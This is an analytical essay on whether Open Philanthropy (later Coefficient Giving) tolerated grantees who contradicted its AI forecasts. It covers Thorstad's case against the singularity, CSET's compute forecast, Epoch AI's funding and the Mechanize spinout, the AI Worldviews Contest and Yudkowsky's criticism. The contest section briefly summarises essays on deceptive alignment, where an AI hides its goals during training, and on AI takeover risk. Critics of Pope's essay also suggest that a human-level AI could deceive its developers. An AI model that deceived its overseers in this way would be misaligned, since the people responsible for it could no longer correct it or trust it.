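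"Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis", by Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson, found no evidence of a revolution in the automation of US jobs between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two existing measures of how vulnerable jobs are to automation explained about 15% of the variation in automation, while the best 25 job features explained about 55%. Those features made sense for older forms of automation, and the same ones mattered throughout the period. Jobs had changed in ways that made them easier to automate. Increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

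The study is stronger evidence against the journalists and consultants Hanson was criticising than against Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance that anyone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2030, so she had no reason to expect job statistics from 2019 to show a revolution. The study's data also end before GPT-3 was released.

It is unclear whether the grant paid for the study. The subject fits Hanson's plan to learn about AI from existing software, and his budget included about $93,000 in wages for an assistant. But the budget ran only until May 2019, seven months before the paper appeared, and by then Scholl was at the Pardee RAND Graduate School.

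### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Open Philanthropy funded Thorstad through his employer, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes a 2018 grant of $3.1 million, partly to hire three early-career research fellows without tenure. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $3.3 million to hire more of these fellows, and Thorstad joined the institute that year. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that most of the funding for his post came from effective altruists and that he had also received grants from Open Philanthropy.

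The Global Priorities Institute published Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* in November 2022, three months after the $2.3 million grant listed in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)*. The hypothesis holds that AI able to improve itself will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad was willing to assume that AI could reach roughly human level, but he objected to the growth predicted after that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it does so in less than 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argued that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gave several reasons to expect slower growth.

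Thorstad doubted a fast takeoff partly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips have kept improving rapidly, but the research effort needed to double chip density grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thought machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, not the researcher.

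Bottlenecks can also slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Hardware also has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them.

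Thorstad's last argument was that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cited research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad doubted that anyone could say what this meant.

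Thorstad then examined two well-known arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped invent the computer. Thorstad answered that a single example from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries remain, cannot show that progress will continue at the same rate.

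Bostrom's argument is more mathematical:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement.

If AI does the designing, the effort put into improving it may grow in proportion to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom also assumed that difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I², so intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. He justified this by supposing that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort had not been constant, and Thorstad concluded that the history of chips suggests rising difficulty.

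Thorstad later weakened his claim. In 2022 he called the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible", but in the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted, he called them "undersupported".

### Can self-improvement outrun diminishing returns?

Davidson had already given the best reply to Thorstad in a 2021 report on explosive growth, which argued that progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that such models already assume diminishing returns.

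Thorstad's example is computer chips, which improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace grew only eighteenfold. If chips had been doing the research, and the amount of research had grown in proportion to their power, effort would have increased far more than difficulty and progress would have sped up. His eighteenfold figure counts against Bostrom's assumption of falling difficulty, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

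This reply is less effective against the bottleneck argument, since more researchers may not help if they lack chips for experiments or if chips approach a physical limit. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop the argument further in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They studied important sectors of the American economy and found that automation helps mainly by moving work from people to machines that improve much faster. They argue that "weak links", the tasks that remain slow to improve, restrain growth even when machines do most of the other tasks. Growth may still accelerate greatly before such limits take effect.

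The evidence on intelligence and computing power is also less clear than Thorstad suggests. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, is now a good candidate. It has doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year. Time horizon isn't the same as general intelligence, but its growth shows that exponential growth in computing power can bring more than linear gains.

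The claim Thorstad disputed was also more extreme than Davidson's takeoff model. He set aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he thought deserved serious consideration. A reader could accept his whole paper and still expect Davidson's three-year takeoff. They disagreed more clearly about what would follow, because Davidson thought AI could far surpass human professionals within a year of matching them.

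The paper poses a greater challenge to Open Philanthropy's spending. Thorstad welcomed attempts by Cotra and Carlsmith, both on Open Philanthropy's staff, to argue, without assuming a singularity, that AI threatens humanity. But he thought they would then have to explain how less powerful AI could defeat people who had more time to react, and why donors should pay now to prevent it. In the podcast he urged philanthropists to spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease.

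### Georgetown's compute forecast

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a $55 million grant in January 2019 to launch CSET, a think tank that advises policymakers on technology and security. Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Two more grants in 2021 added about $47 million, and CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder.

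Five months after the last of these grants, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, argued that the growth of training compute would soon slow. They started from OpenAI's 2018 estimate of compute growth, which they gave as a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. Using the rental price of Google's AI chips, they calculated that a model on this trend would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than American GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027, only eleven months later.

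Lohn and Musser expected the growth trend in computing power used to train the largest models to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. The largest models since GPT-3 had fallen behind it. They estimated that if the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would take every AI chip in every cloud data centre three years. Developers might not be able to use so many chips anyway, because a large model has to be split among them, and the traffic between chips gets harder to manage as the model grows.

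Cotra's biological anchors model assumed that developers would keep spending more, but along a much lower path than the one in *AI and Compute*, so this does not challenge her model. The following table compares the costs and dates in *AI and Compute* with the largest budget in her model, assuming that budget grows steadily from $1 million at the start of 2020 to $1 billion at the start of 2025 and doubles every two years after that.

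| Date | Cost on the 3.4-month trend | Largest budget in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | $16 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | $48 million |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | $110 million |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | $760 million |
| June 2026 | More than American GDP | $1.7 billion |

Lohn and Musser's main conclusion does not conflict with Cotra's report, which they never mention. The trend they called unsustainable is over 10,000 times above Cotra's path by June 2026. They also thought a government could easily afford even a $2 billion training run, and Cotra's path does not reach that cost until 2027.

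Lohn and Musser thought the price of computation was halving about every four years, whereas Cotra's model assumed two and a half. In the worked path through her model that ends in 2039, using their figure adds only about three years. They also had doubts about connecting ever more chips, a problem that could have caused a larger delay, but they gave no date at which it would stop progress.

Lohn and Musser were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than two-million-fold in the six years after GPT-3, compared with about 2,000-fold at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Epoch measured. In 2026, the whole industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, far below the cost Lohn and Musser had projected for one model.

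The Georgetown researchers were less successful in predicting what would replace the growth in compute. They expected AI research to turn towards better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend their rivals. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Since then, Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute has kept growing three- to fourfold a year, which is closer to Cotra's spending forecast than to the Georgetown analysis.

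### Does a university post make disagreement cheaper?

A university post protects a grantee most when the university pays for it. Hanson had tenure, and wrote in his proposal that he was free to spend most of his time as he chose. Nobody had funded his work on brain emulations. Without the grant he would probably have studied something other than AI, but he would still have had his job. He therefore had much less to lose than an employee of a nonprofit with one main donor.

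Thorstad was in a weaker position, since he had no tenure and worked at an institute that relied on Open Philanthropy's funding. But the philosophers who might hire him next didn't rely on it. Academic philosophy rewards people for refuting prominent colleagues, and he told Into AI Safety that he chose the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it well enough to deserve a reply. He later became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. A researcher whose career is entirely in AI safety has fewer potential employers who don't depend on the same donors.

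Publishing him did not visibly hurt the institute's funding. Good Ventures lists grants to it of $2.5 million in February 2023 (*Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)*) and $3.1 million that October.

Academics do hold back for other reasons. In October 2025, while Vanderbilt was considering an agreement offered by the Trump administration, Thorstad declined to give his opinion of it because he lacked tenure. He also warned that when very large funders enter a small academic field, "everybody is saying what those very large funders want to hear". His own career is an exception, and he credited effective altruists with being unusually willing to fund and invite their critics.

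CSET carries Georgetown's name, but its finances are more like Epoch's. It relies on money from outside the university, and its analysts are not tenured professors. In its *Funding Policy*, CSET promises intellectual independence and says its staff choose research topics themselves or in response to policymakers' questions. *AI and Compute* is a poor test of that promise because it hardly contradicted Open Philanthropy's forecast.

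When academics lose little by disagreeing with a funder, the funder may also find their disagreement easy to ignore. In an online comment, Thorstad recalled that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its best-known reports. He wrote that some reviewers were unenthusiastic and that Open Philanthropy did not always act on what they said.

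## What Open Philanthropy did after being contradicted

Open Philanthropy kept funding Epoch AI after Epoch began publishing figures that differed from Cotra's, and the grants tended to get larger. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more. Nine of them came from Open Philanthropy, which Epoch lists under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose | Place in the disagreement |
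|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Before it began |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support | After the image study of algorithmic progress |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | After the first Direct Approach paper |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support | After the review of explosive growth |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Same month as GATE |
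| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Same month as Erdil's essay |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres | 11 months after the essay |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget | 15 months after the essay |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | 18 months after the essay |
| Total | $47,845,707 | | |

The last grant is nearly as large as the eight before it put together. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) asked donors for $3 million for that year's plans and said it could make good use of another $10 million. The October grant was much larger than the two sums combined, though it may be meant to cover several years. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025. At that rate the grant alone would last four and a half years, but if spending keeps growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, it would last about a year and a half.

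Only $3.4 million of the total was for named projects. The rest was general support, so Epoch could spend it on research that contradicted the funder.

### How much Epoch depends on one funder

The other donations with a stated amount add up to $2.2 million, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the investor Jaan Tallinn and a donor named Likith Govindaiah. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore

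47.8 ÷ (47.8 + 2.2) ≈ 96%.

This leaves out smaller gifts, a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose size Epoch does not give, and all of Epoch's paid work. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and clients together. The funder's two grants on the 2025 list total $8.6 million, or about 83% of that amount if Epoch counted them in full.

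No other donor on the list could replace Coefficient Giving. Everything the others have given since 2023 would pay for about five months of Epoch's spending at its 2025 rate. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch would have some time to adjust, since it raised about $5 million more in 2025 than it spent, but it would then have to shrink or do much more work for AI companies and investors. Its managers must know this whenever they publish something the funder might dislike. That gives them a motive to anticipate the funder's reaction, though the figures can't show whether they act on it.

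### The founding of Mechanize

The relationship faced its hardest test in April 2025, when three of the researchers behind Epoch's disagreements with Open Philanthropy started a company to automate work. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that they would build simulated workplaces where AI could practise whole jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success. An AI trained this way tries a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The founders wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible, and noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

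The company's business plan relied on the argument Erdil and Barnett had made for Epoch a month earlier, that most of AI's value would come from ordinary jobs and not from research. They disagreed with Open Philanthropy's staff on this point.

The reaction was hostile. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, accused Besiroglu of betrayal. Another critic thought the news all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay about another month.

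Some critics asked whether Epoch had used money meant for safety to train people who would now speed AI up. One of them noted in an online discussion that in early 2023 Epoch had been raising money to last until September 2025. If Epoch's outlook changed in between, the critic wrote, it might have been spending donations from people who would not have given to the later organisation, and it might owe them a refund. The critic did not accuse Epoch of misspending money and thought it could fairly reply that the donors had paid for forecasts and data and had received them.

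Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. They pointed out that Mechanize's founders had long been open about their scepticism, so a funder that cared about its grantees' opinions could have asked. One suggested that funders should consider everything an organisation does, as well as the proposal it submits.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, joined the discussion and wrote that his staff held a range of views, which he thought Epoch needed in order to work out what would happen. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He also noted that people who expected AI much sooner than he did relied heavily on Epoch's work, and gave AI 2027 as an example.

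Sevilla's own views were quite different from those of a typical safety funder. That month he put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%, and said he worried much more about concentrated power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover. On balance he favoured faster development, so that people alive today could benefit from it.

Sevilla gave a fuller answer in June, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). By his count, four employees had left for Mechanize, one more than the three founders named in its announcement. He compared them with Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, who had left to start the safety group Apollo Research. He thought it natural for staff with different beliefs to go in different directions. If they wanted to make money from their work at Epoch, he wrote, Epoch might negotiate a fair price. This partly answered a question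 from the April discussion about whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks.

### What the grant of April 2025 can show

Epoch lists the $8.5 million grant under the month its researchers announced Mechanize and Erdil published his essay. The grant was not necessarily a response to these events, because the list gives only the month and the funder may have decided earlier.

Such a date is weak evidence, as the previous large grant shows. Epoch lists that grant under April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025 as the award date for the same sum, $4,132,488. Epoch's accounts fit its own date better. If it had raised both this grant and the $8.5 million in 2025, the total would have been $12.6 million, more than the $10.3 million it reported from all sources. The two records may mark different steps, such as approval and payment,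 but they are ten months apart. A one-month error would be enough to move the April 2025 grant to the other side of the Mechanize announcement.

The three grants of 2026 are better evidence. Coefficient Giving's staff gave Epoch another $26.1 million after having almost a year or more to consider Mechanize, Erdil's essay and Sevilla's remarks. However, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who had disagreed with the funder most, had all left Epoch by then, so it was no longer paying them.

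### Epoch's rules on independence

Epoch AI lists six questions it asks before working with a partner, including whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It wants to be able to say what it believes to be true, whoever paid for the research. Sevilla's June 2025 essay had a similar list of five questions that left out editorial independence, although he promised that Epoch would always share what the data showed instead of fitting it to a narrative.

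Epoch's other policies also bear on its independence. It prefers projects whose results it can publish, and it tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It also takes no position on whether progress in AI is good for the world, a subject on which it might otherwise have to agree or disagree with a safety funder.

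Epoch's best-documented failure involved OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and acknowledged that the exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the test. He promised that Epoch would name the funders of any future benchmark at release, keep ownership of it, and offer other companies access on equal terms.

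Epoch would not necessarily be more independent if it relied less on Coefficient Giving. The most obvious alternative funders are the companies whose models it evaluates, and they have a more direct interest in particular results. A large general support grant makes it easier for Epoch to turn down a contract with bad terms. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial interest in the growth of the industry it forecasts.

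An editorial independence rule protects researchers from a funder who demands changes. It does much less to keep researchers from adjusting their work to what they expect the funder to want, or to keep the funder from picking people it trusts.

The two organisations have also been close since Epoch AI launched, when it described collaboration with Open Philanthropy as part of its work. In early 2025 Epoch separated from the charity that had handled its finances and became an independent nonprofit with its own board. According to Epoch, the board members in January 2026 were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had built Open Philanthropy's two best-known forecasting models, which Epoch had spent three years revising.

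Davidson had already moved to Forethought, and there is no sign that he or Cotra used the board position to influence Epoch's results. Both had helped Epoch with work that contradicted their own. But a board oversees an organisation's director, and it is hard to call Epoch an outside critic of the funder when Davidson and Cotra, who wrote the funder's models, help to run it.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

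Open Philanthropy had sought disagreement two years before the Mechanize affair. In November 2022 it announced a contest, saying it wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI" and find considerations it had missed. The Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced a similar competition earlier that year, and Open Philanthropy credited it with the idea. The contest opened in March 2023 and also accepted work posted since September 2022.

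In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) said the contest aimed to find ideas that could change the staff's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Of the 135 entries, two won $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000. The Forecasting Research Institute received its separate prize at the same time. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records the $225,000 for the six essays under August 2023. That is about 3% of Epoch's April grant and under $1,700 per entry.

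One first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH*, which argued that low long-term interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that financial markets are badly wrong. The reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years, or dead, has little reason to put money aside today, so borrowers have to offer more to get it. In the standard economic model,

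real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth).

With impatience of 1%, a multiplier of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30% instead, the rate is 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as extra impatience, adding about five percentage points to the rate. Expecting either rapid growth or extinction from AI should therefore push rates up, but real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low.

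The other first prize went to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), which argued that the sudden rise of human abilities is no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that evolution improved animals slowly until humans appeared, and human civilisation then advanced extremely fast. Pope argues that this happened because humans began to pass on their knowledge, whereas almost everything other animals learn is lost when they die. AI developers already put most of their computing power into learning that accumulates, so in his view they have no such step left to take.

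David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals by behaving well during training, has less than a 1% chance of happening by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe or takeover from how often comparable events have occurred. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people probably does not threaten humanity's survival, and to Alex Bates, who argued that the risk looks smaller once forecasters account for uncertainty about each step toward disaster.

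### Did the essays change anyone's mind?

A reader asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy. Schukraft replied that even for the judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for the best challenges to the judges' outlook. The announcement had already stated that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays and had rewarded some for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. It added that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently.

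Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked more specifically whether any essay had done for anyone what the contest's rules counted as useful, such as changing a judge's central estimate, changing how widely the estimate was spread, or clarifying what a disagreement depended on. The judges did not answer in that discussion. Their estimates had ranged so widely that a few judges could have changed theirs a lot without it showing in a statement about their collective views.

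Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also complained that this silence left readers unable to tell which arguments the judges had found convincing, which had only clarified a disagreement and which they had dismissed. The entrants and judges had done a great deal of work, and he expected most of it to go to waste. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on timelines, was disappointed that five of the six winners were about risk. He thought entrants should have known in advance if the judges cared more about that subject. Others were upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be rewarding reassuring arguments just as AI was becoming more urgent.

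Zach Stein-Perlman expected Open Philanthropy's high status to lead people to trust the winning essays and add them to reading lists despite the disclaimers. This worried him because he thought Bates's essay used a hopeless method and two other winners offered very weak evidence even if they were right. One commenter blamed the community for deferring too much, rather than the funder for holding a contest. Open Philanthropy has been accused of suppressing dissent, but Stein-Perlman feared that its approval would make criticism of its own views too influential.

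The essay on interest rates drew the most objections. Several readers thought it was obvious in 2023 that markets were ignoring advanced AI, and that confirming this taught them little. Sanders defended the essay by arguing that investors' opinions are some evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. He had made a related argument about AI companies. If a company had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years, that chance would be worth about $10 trillion, yet nobody was investing close to that much. This evidence has since weakened because spending on AI has grown so much.

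Most critics accepted the choice that Chow and colleagues had offered and concluded that markets were wrong. Barnett instead doubted that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates at all. Investors might save more if they hoped for longer lives or feared missing out on enormous gains, and more saving pushes rates down. If he was right, low rates would be weak evidence of what markets expected.

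Pope's critics thought he had answered a weaker claim than the one people made. In their view, the warning was about AI at or above human level, which could reflect on its own training and deceive its developers. Even a modest improvement at that level might let the AI outwit them. Pope replied that his essay had considered two ways AI might suddenly improve and had argued that both were manageable. Another critic published a long response to the essay's account of evolution, partly because the first prize had made the essay so visible.

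Sevilla was among the critics of Bates's essay. Bates had combined survey answers about each step towards an AI disaster as if they were independent, but people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose there are two steps, and one forecaster gives each a 90% probability while another gives each 10%. Their own forecasts of disaster are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If each step's answer is drawn separately from either forecaster, the possible results are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. The error grows with more steps. Sevilla did defend Bates's method of averaging different people's forecasts, which other readers had attacked.

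### Paying for data that everyone uses

By its own account, the funder has found Epoch's data more useful than the essays. Epoch AI quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient Giving, as saying that timelines are a key question for the funder's grantmaking strategy, and that his team found Epoch's reports "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" when updating its timelines analysis. This is the closest thing to a public explanation of why the funder kept supporting Epoch. The entry for Good Ventures' $4.1 million grant describes Epoch's research on trends in AI but gives no reason for the renewal.

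Muehlhauser's remark also describes how Epoch's disagreements reached the funder. Updating a model like Cotra's requires a rate of algorithmic progress, a price for computation and a path for spending, all of which Epoch measures. Its figures can change the funder's forecast without anyone at Coefficient Giving having to concede an argument.

Other users want the same numbers for different purposes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, took an estimate of recent software progress from Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Rohin Shah said that Google DeepMind applied a method it had developed with Epoch to its own unreleased models. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, said that all camps in Washington trusted Epoch. These comments come from people who disagree about how soon AI will transform the world, but Epoch chose which ones to publish,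 so they are not a fair sample of opinion.

For this reason, renewed funding is weak evidence that the funder tolerates dissent. A funder that disliked Erdil's conclusions might still pay for Epoch's work because it needs the data. Suppose, for illustration, that a tolerant funder would renew Epoch's grant 95% of the time, and an intolerant one that needed the data would renew it 80% of the time. If the two kinds of funder seemed equally likely beforehand, a renewal would raise the probability that the funder is tolerant from 50% to only 54%. If the grantee produced only opinions, and an intolerant funder would renew its grant just 30% of the time, a renewal would raise that probability to 76%.

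MIRI was closer to that second kind of grantee. The funder stopped supporting it, but MIRI's plans were changing at the same time. Continuing to fund Epoch was also easier than it looks, because Epoch's main published models gave earlier dates than Cotra's first forecast. Coefficient Giving has never had to decide whether to keep buying data from an institute whose official position was that AI safety could wait.

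The form of the grants is stronger evidence than their renewal that Coefficient Giving did not pick grantees for agreeing with it about the danger of AI. If it had wanted only data, it could have restricted its funding to trackers and benchmarks, as it did in March 2026. Instead, about 93% of its money was general support, which also pays for the newsletter that published Erdil's essay. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million in general support to an organisation whose director had said publicly that he had grown more sceptical of AI risk and favoured faster development.

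## The dispute over whether funding shaped grantees' conclusions

A grantee with general support can publish what it likes, but it may still think about what its funder wants to read. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its grants. He had been making such claims in private and felt guilty that nobody could answer them, so he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and asked for evidence that he was wrong. Several people who had worked for the funder, advised it or taken its money replied. In the discussion, Yudkowsky also suggested that grantees had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear.

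### The accusation

Yudkowsky objected to two beliefs he attributed to Open Philanthropy. One was that AGI was most likely 30 or more years away, which he took from Cotra's report. The other was that AI had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity. For the second, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps towards disaster. Yudkowsky considers this method a fallacy, because a forecaster who slightly underestimates the probability of each step will greatly underestimate the overall risk. For example, six steps at 80% each give a 26% risk, while six at 60% give less than 5%.

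His main evidence that these beliefs controlled funding was his memory of staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on roughly these views. He said he would change his mind if someone showed that people with earlier dates or higher risk estimates had decided where large sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Letting staff argue, or inviting dissenters to give talks and come to parties, would not be enough, because he thought an organisation could do all of that and still spend its money as if the dissenters were wrong.

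He also ruled out anything said after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On the EA Forum, where he posted the same text, he explained that ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned people contemptuous looks. He believed Open Philanthropy's staff had arrived at whatever views would get them the best mix of looks from the people they cared about, so only their earlier opinions could show how they reasoned when it was still embarrassing to believe in short timelines.

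Some readers questioned the premise that the funder's beliefs were bad. One of them, titotal, pointed out that neither AGI nor a catastrophe had happened yet. Matthew Barnett, by then at Mechanize, noted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Cotra had defined transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. His own median for that was about 2045, so he still found her date reasonable. Another reader tried to apply the same standard to Yudkowsky. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds, not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might "have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The reader took 2028 to 2030 as his implied median and judged his forecast only slightly better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than giving wrong numbers.

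### What staff told grantees about their views

One reply, evidently from Rohin Shah, directly contradicts the picture of a funder that made its opinions known. Shah had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. He and his colleagues once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". Shah found this frustrating and argued at the time that CHAI's researchers had strong opinions of their own and would not adopt the funder's without questioning them.

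This is one conversation, and Shah did not say what the question was, but it shows that at least one member of staff saw a risk of grantees tailoring their views and tried to prevent it. Yudkowsky's memory of being told what to expect may also be accurate. Different staff may have followed different rules, or been franker with an organisation whose work they doubted. Keeping their views from grantees was also less useful once Open Philanthropy had published long reports on these subjects, since any grantee could read them and guess the rest.

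Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. If these accounts are right, grantees who shaped their work to fit the published forecasts would have been matching a later date than many of the funder's own advisers expected. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that misconceptions were spreading about what the funder's catastrophic risk team paid for and why.

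Shah admitted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He agreed that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. He compared it to the deference that Yudkowsky himself receives from rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Shah thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

### Which futures the grants were for

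Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, answered the charge about money by saying that many of Open Philanthropy's staff believed AI would come within 30 years and carried more than a 10% risk. More importantly, he said, they concentrated on the case where AI came soon and was dangerous because they thought their grants could do the most good there. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at sooner and riskier scenarios than the ones Yudkowsky described.

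A funder can favor grants that matter most if AI arrives early, even if its own median forecast is late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 20% chance to AI within 20 years and an 80% chance to a later arrival. Suppose also that a grant made today does ten times as much good if AI arrives early, because there is less time for anyone else to do the work. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected benefit, and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Over 70% of the expected benefit comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely, so it should give that scenario the most weight when choosing grants.

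Shlegeris cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036, and that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given AI a lower priority. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims, and for none of his claims about risk. He did not break down grants by the scenario they were meant for, which would have been the best test.

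Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, gave a similar account. He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained, and whether it was already doing those things. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the losses, but doesn't need an exact forecast of its price. He also doubted that people with shorter timelines would have made better grants. As he remembered it, many of them wanted to spend less on policy and more on technical research, and some treated the amount of money spent as a measure of success. He did not wish Open Philanthropy had been more eager to spend, even if AGI was only a year away.

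A researcher who wanted to please a funder that was planning for early AI had no obvious reason to argue for a date of 2050. The funder might have more readily welcomed work that would be useful if AI came soon.

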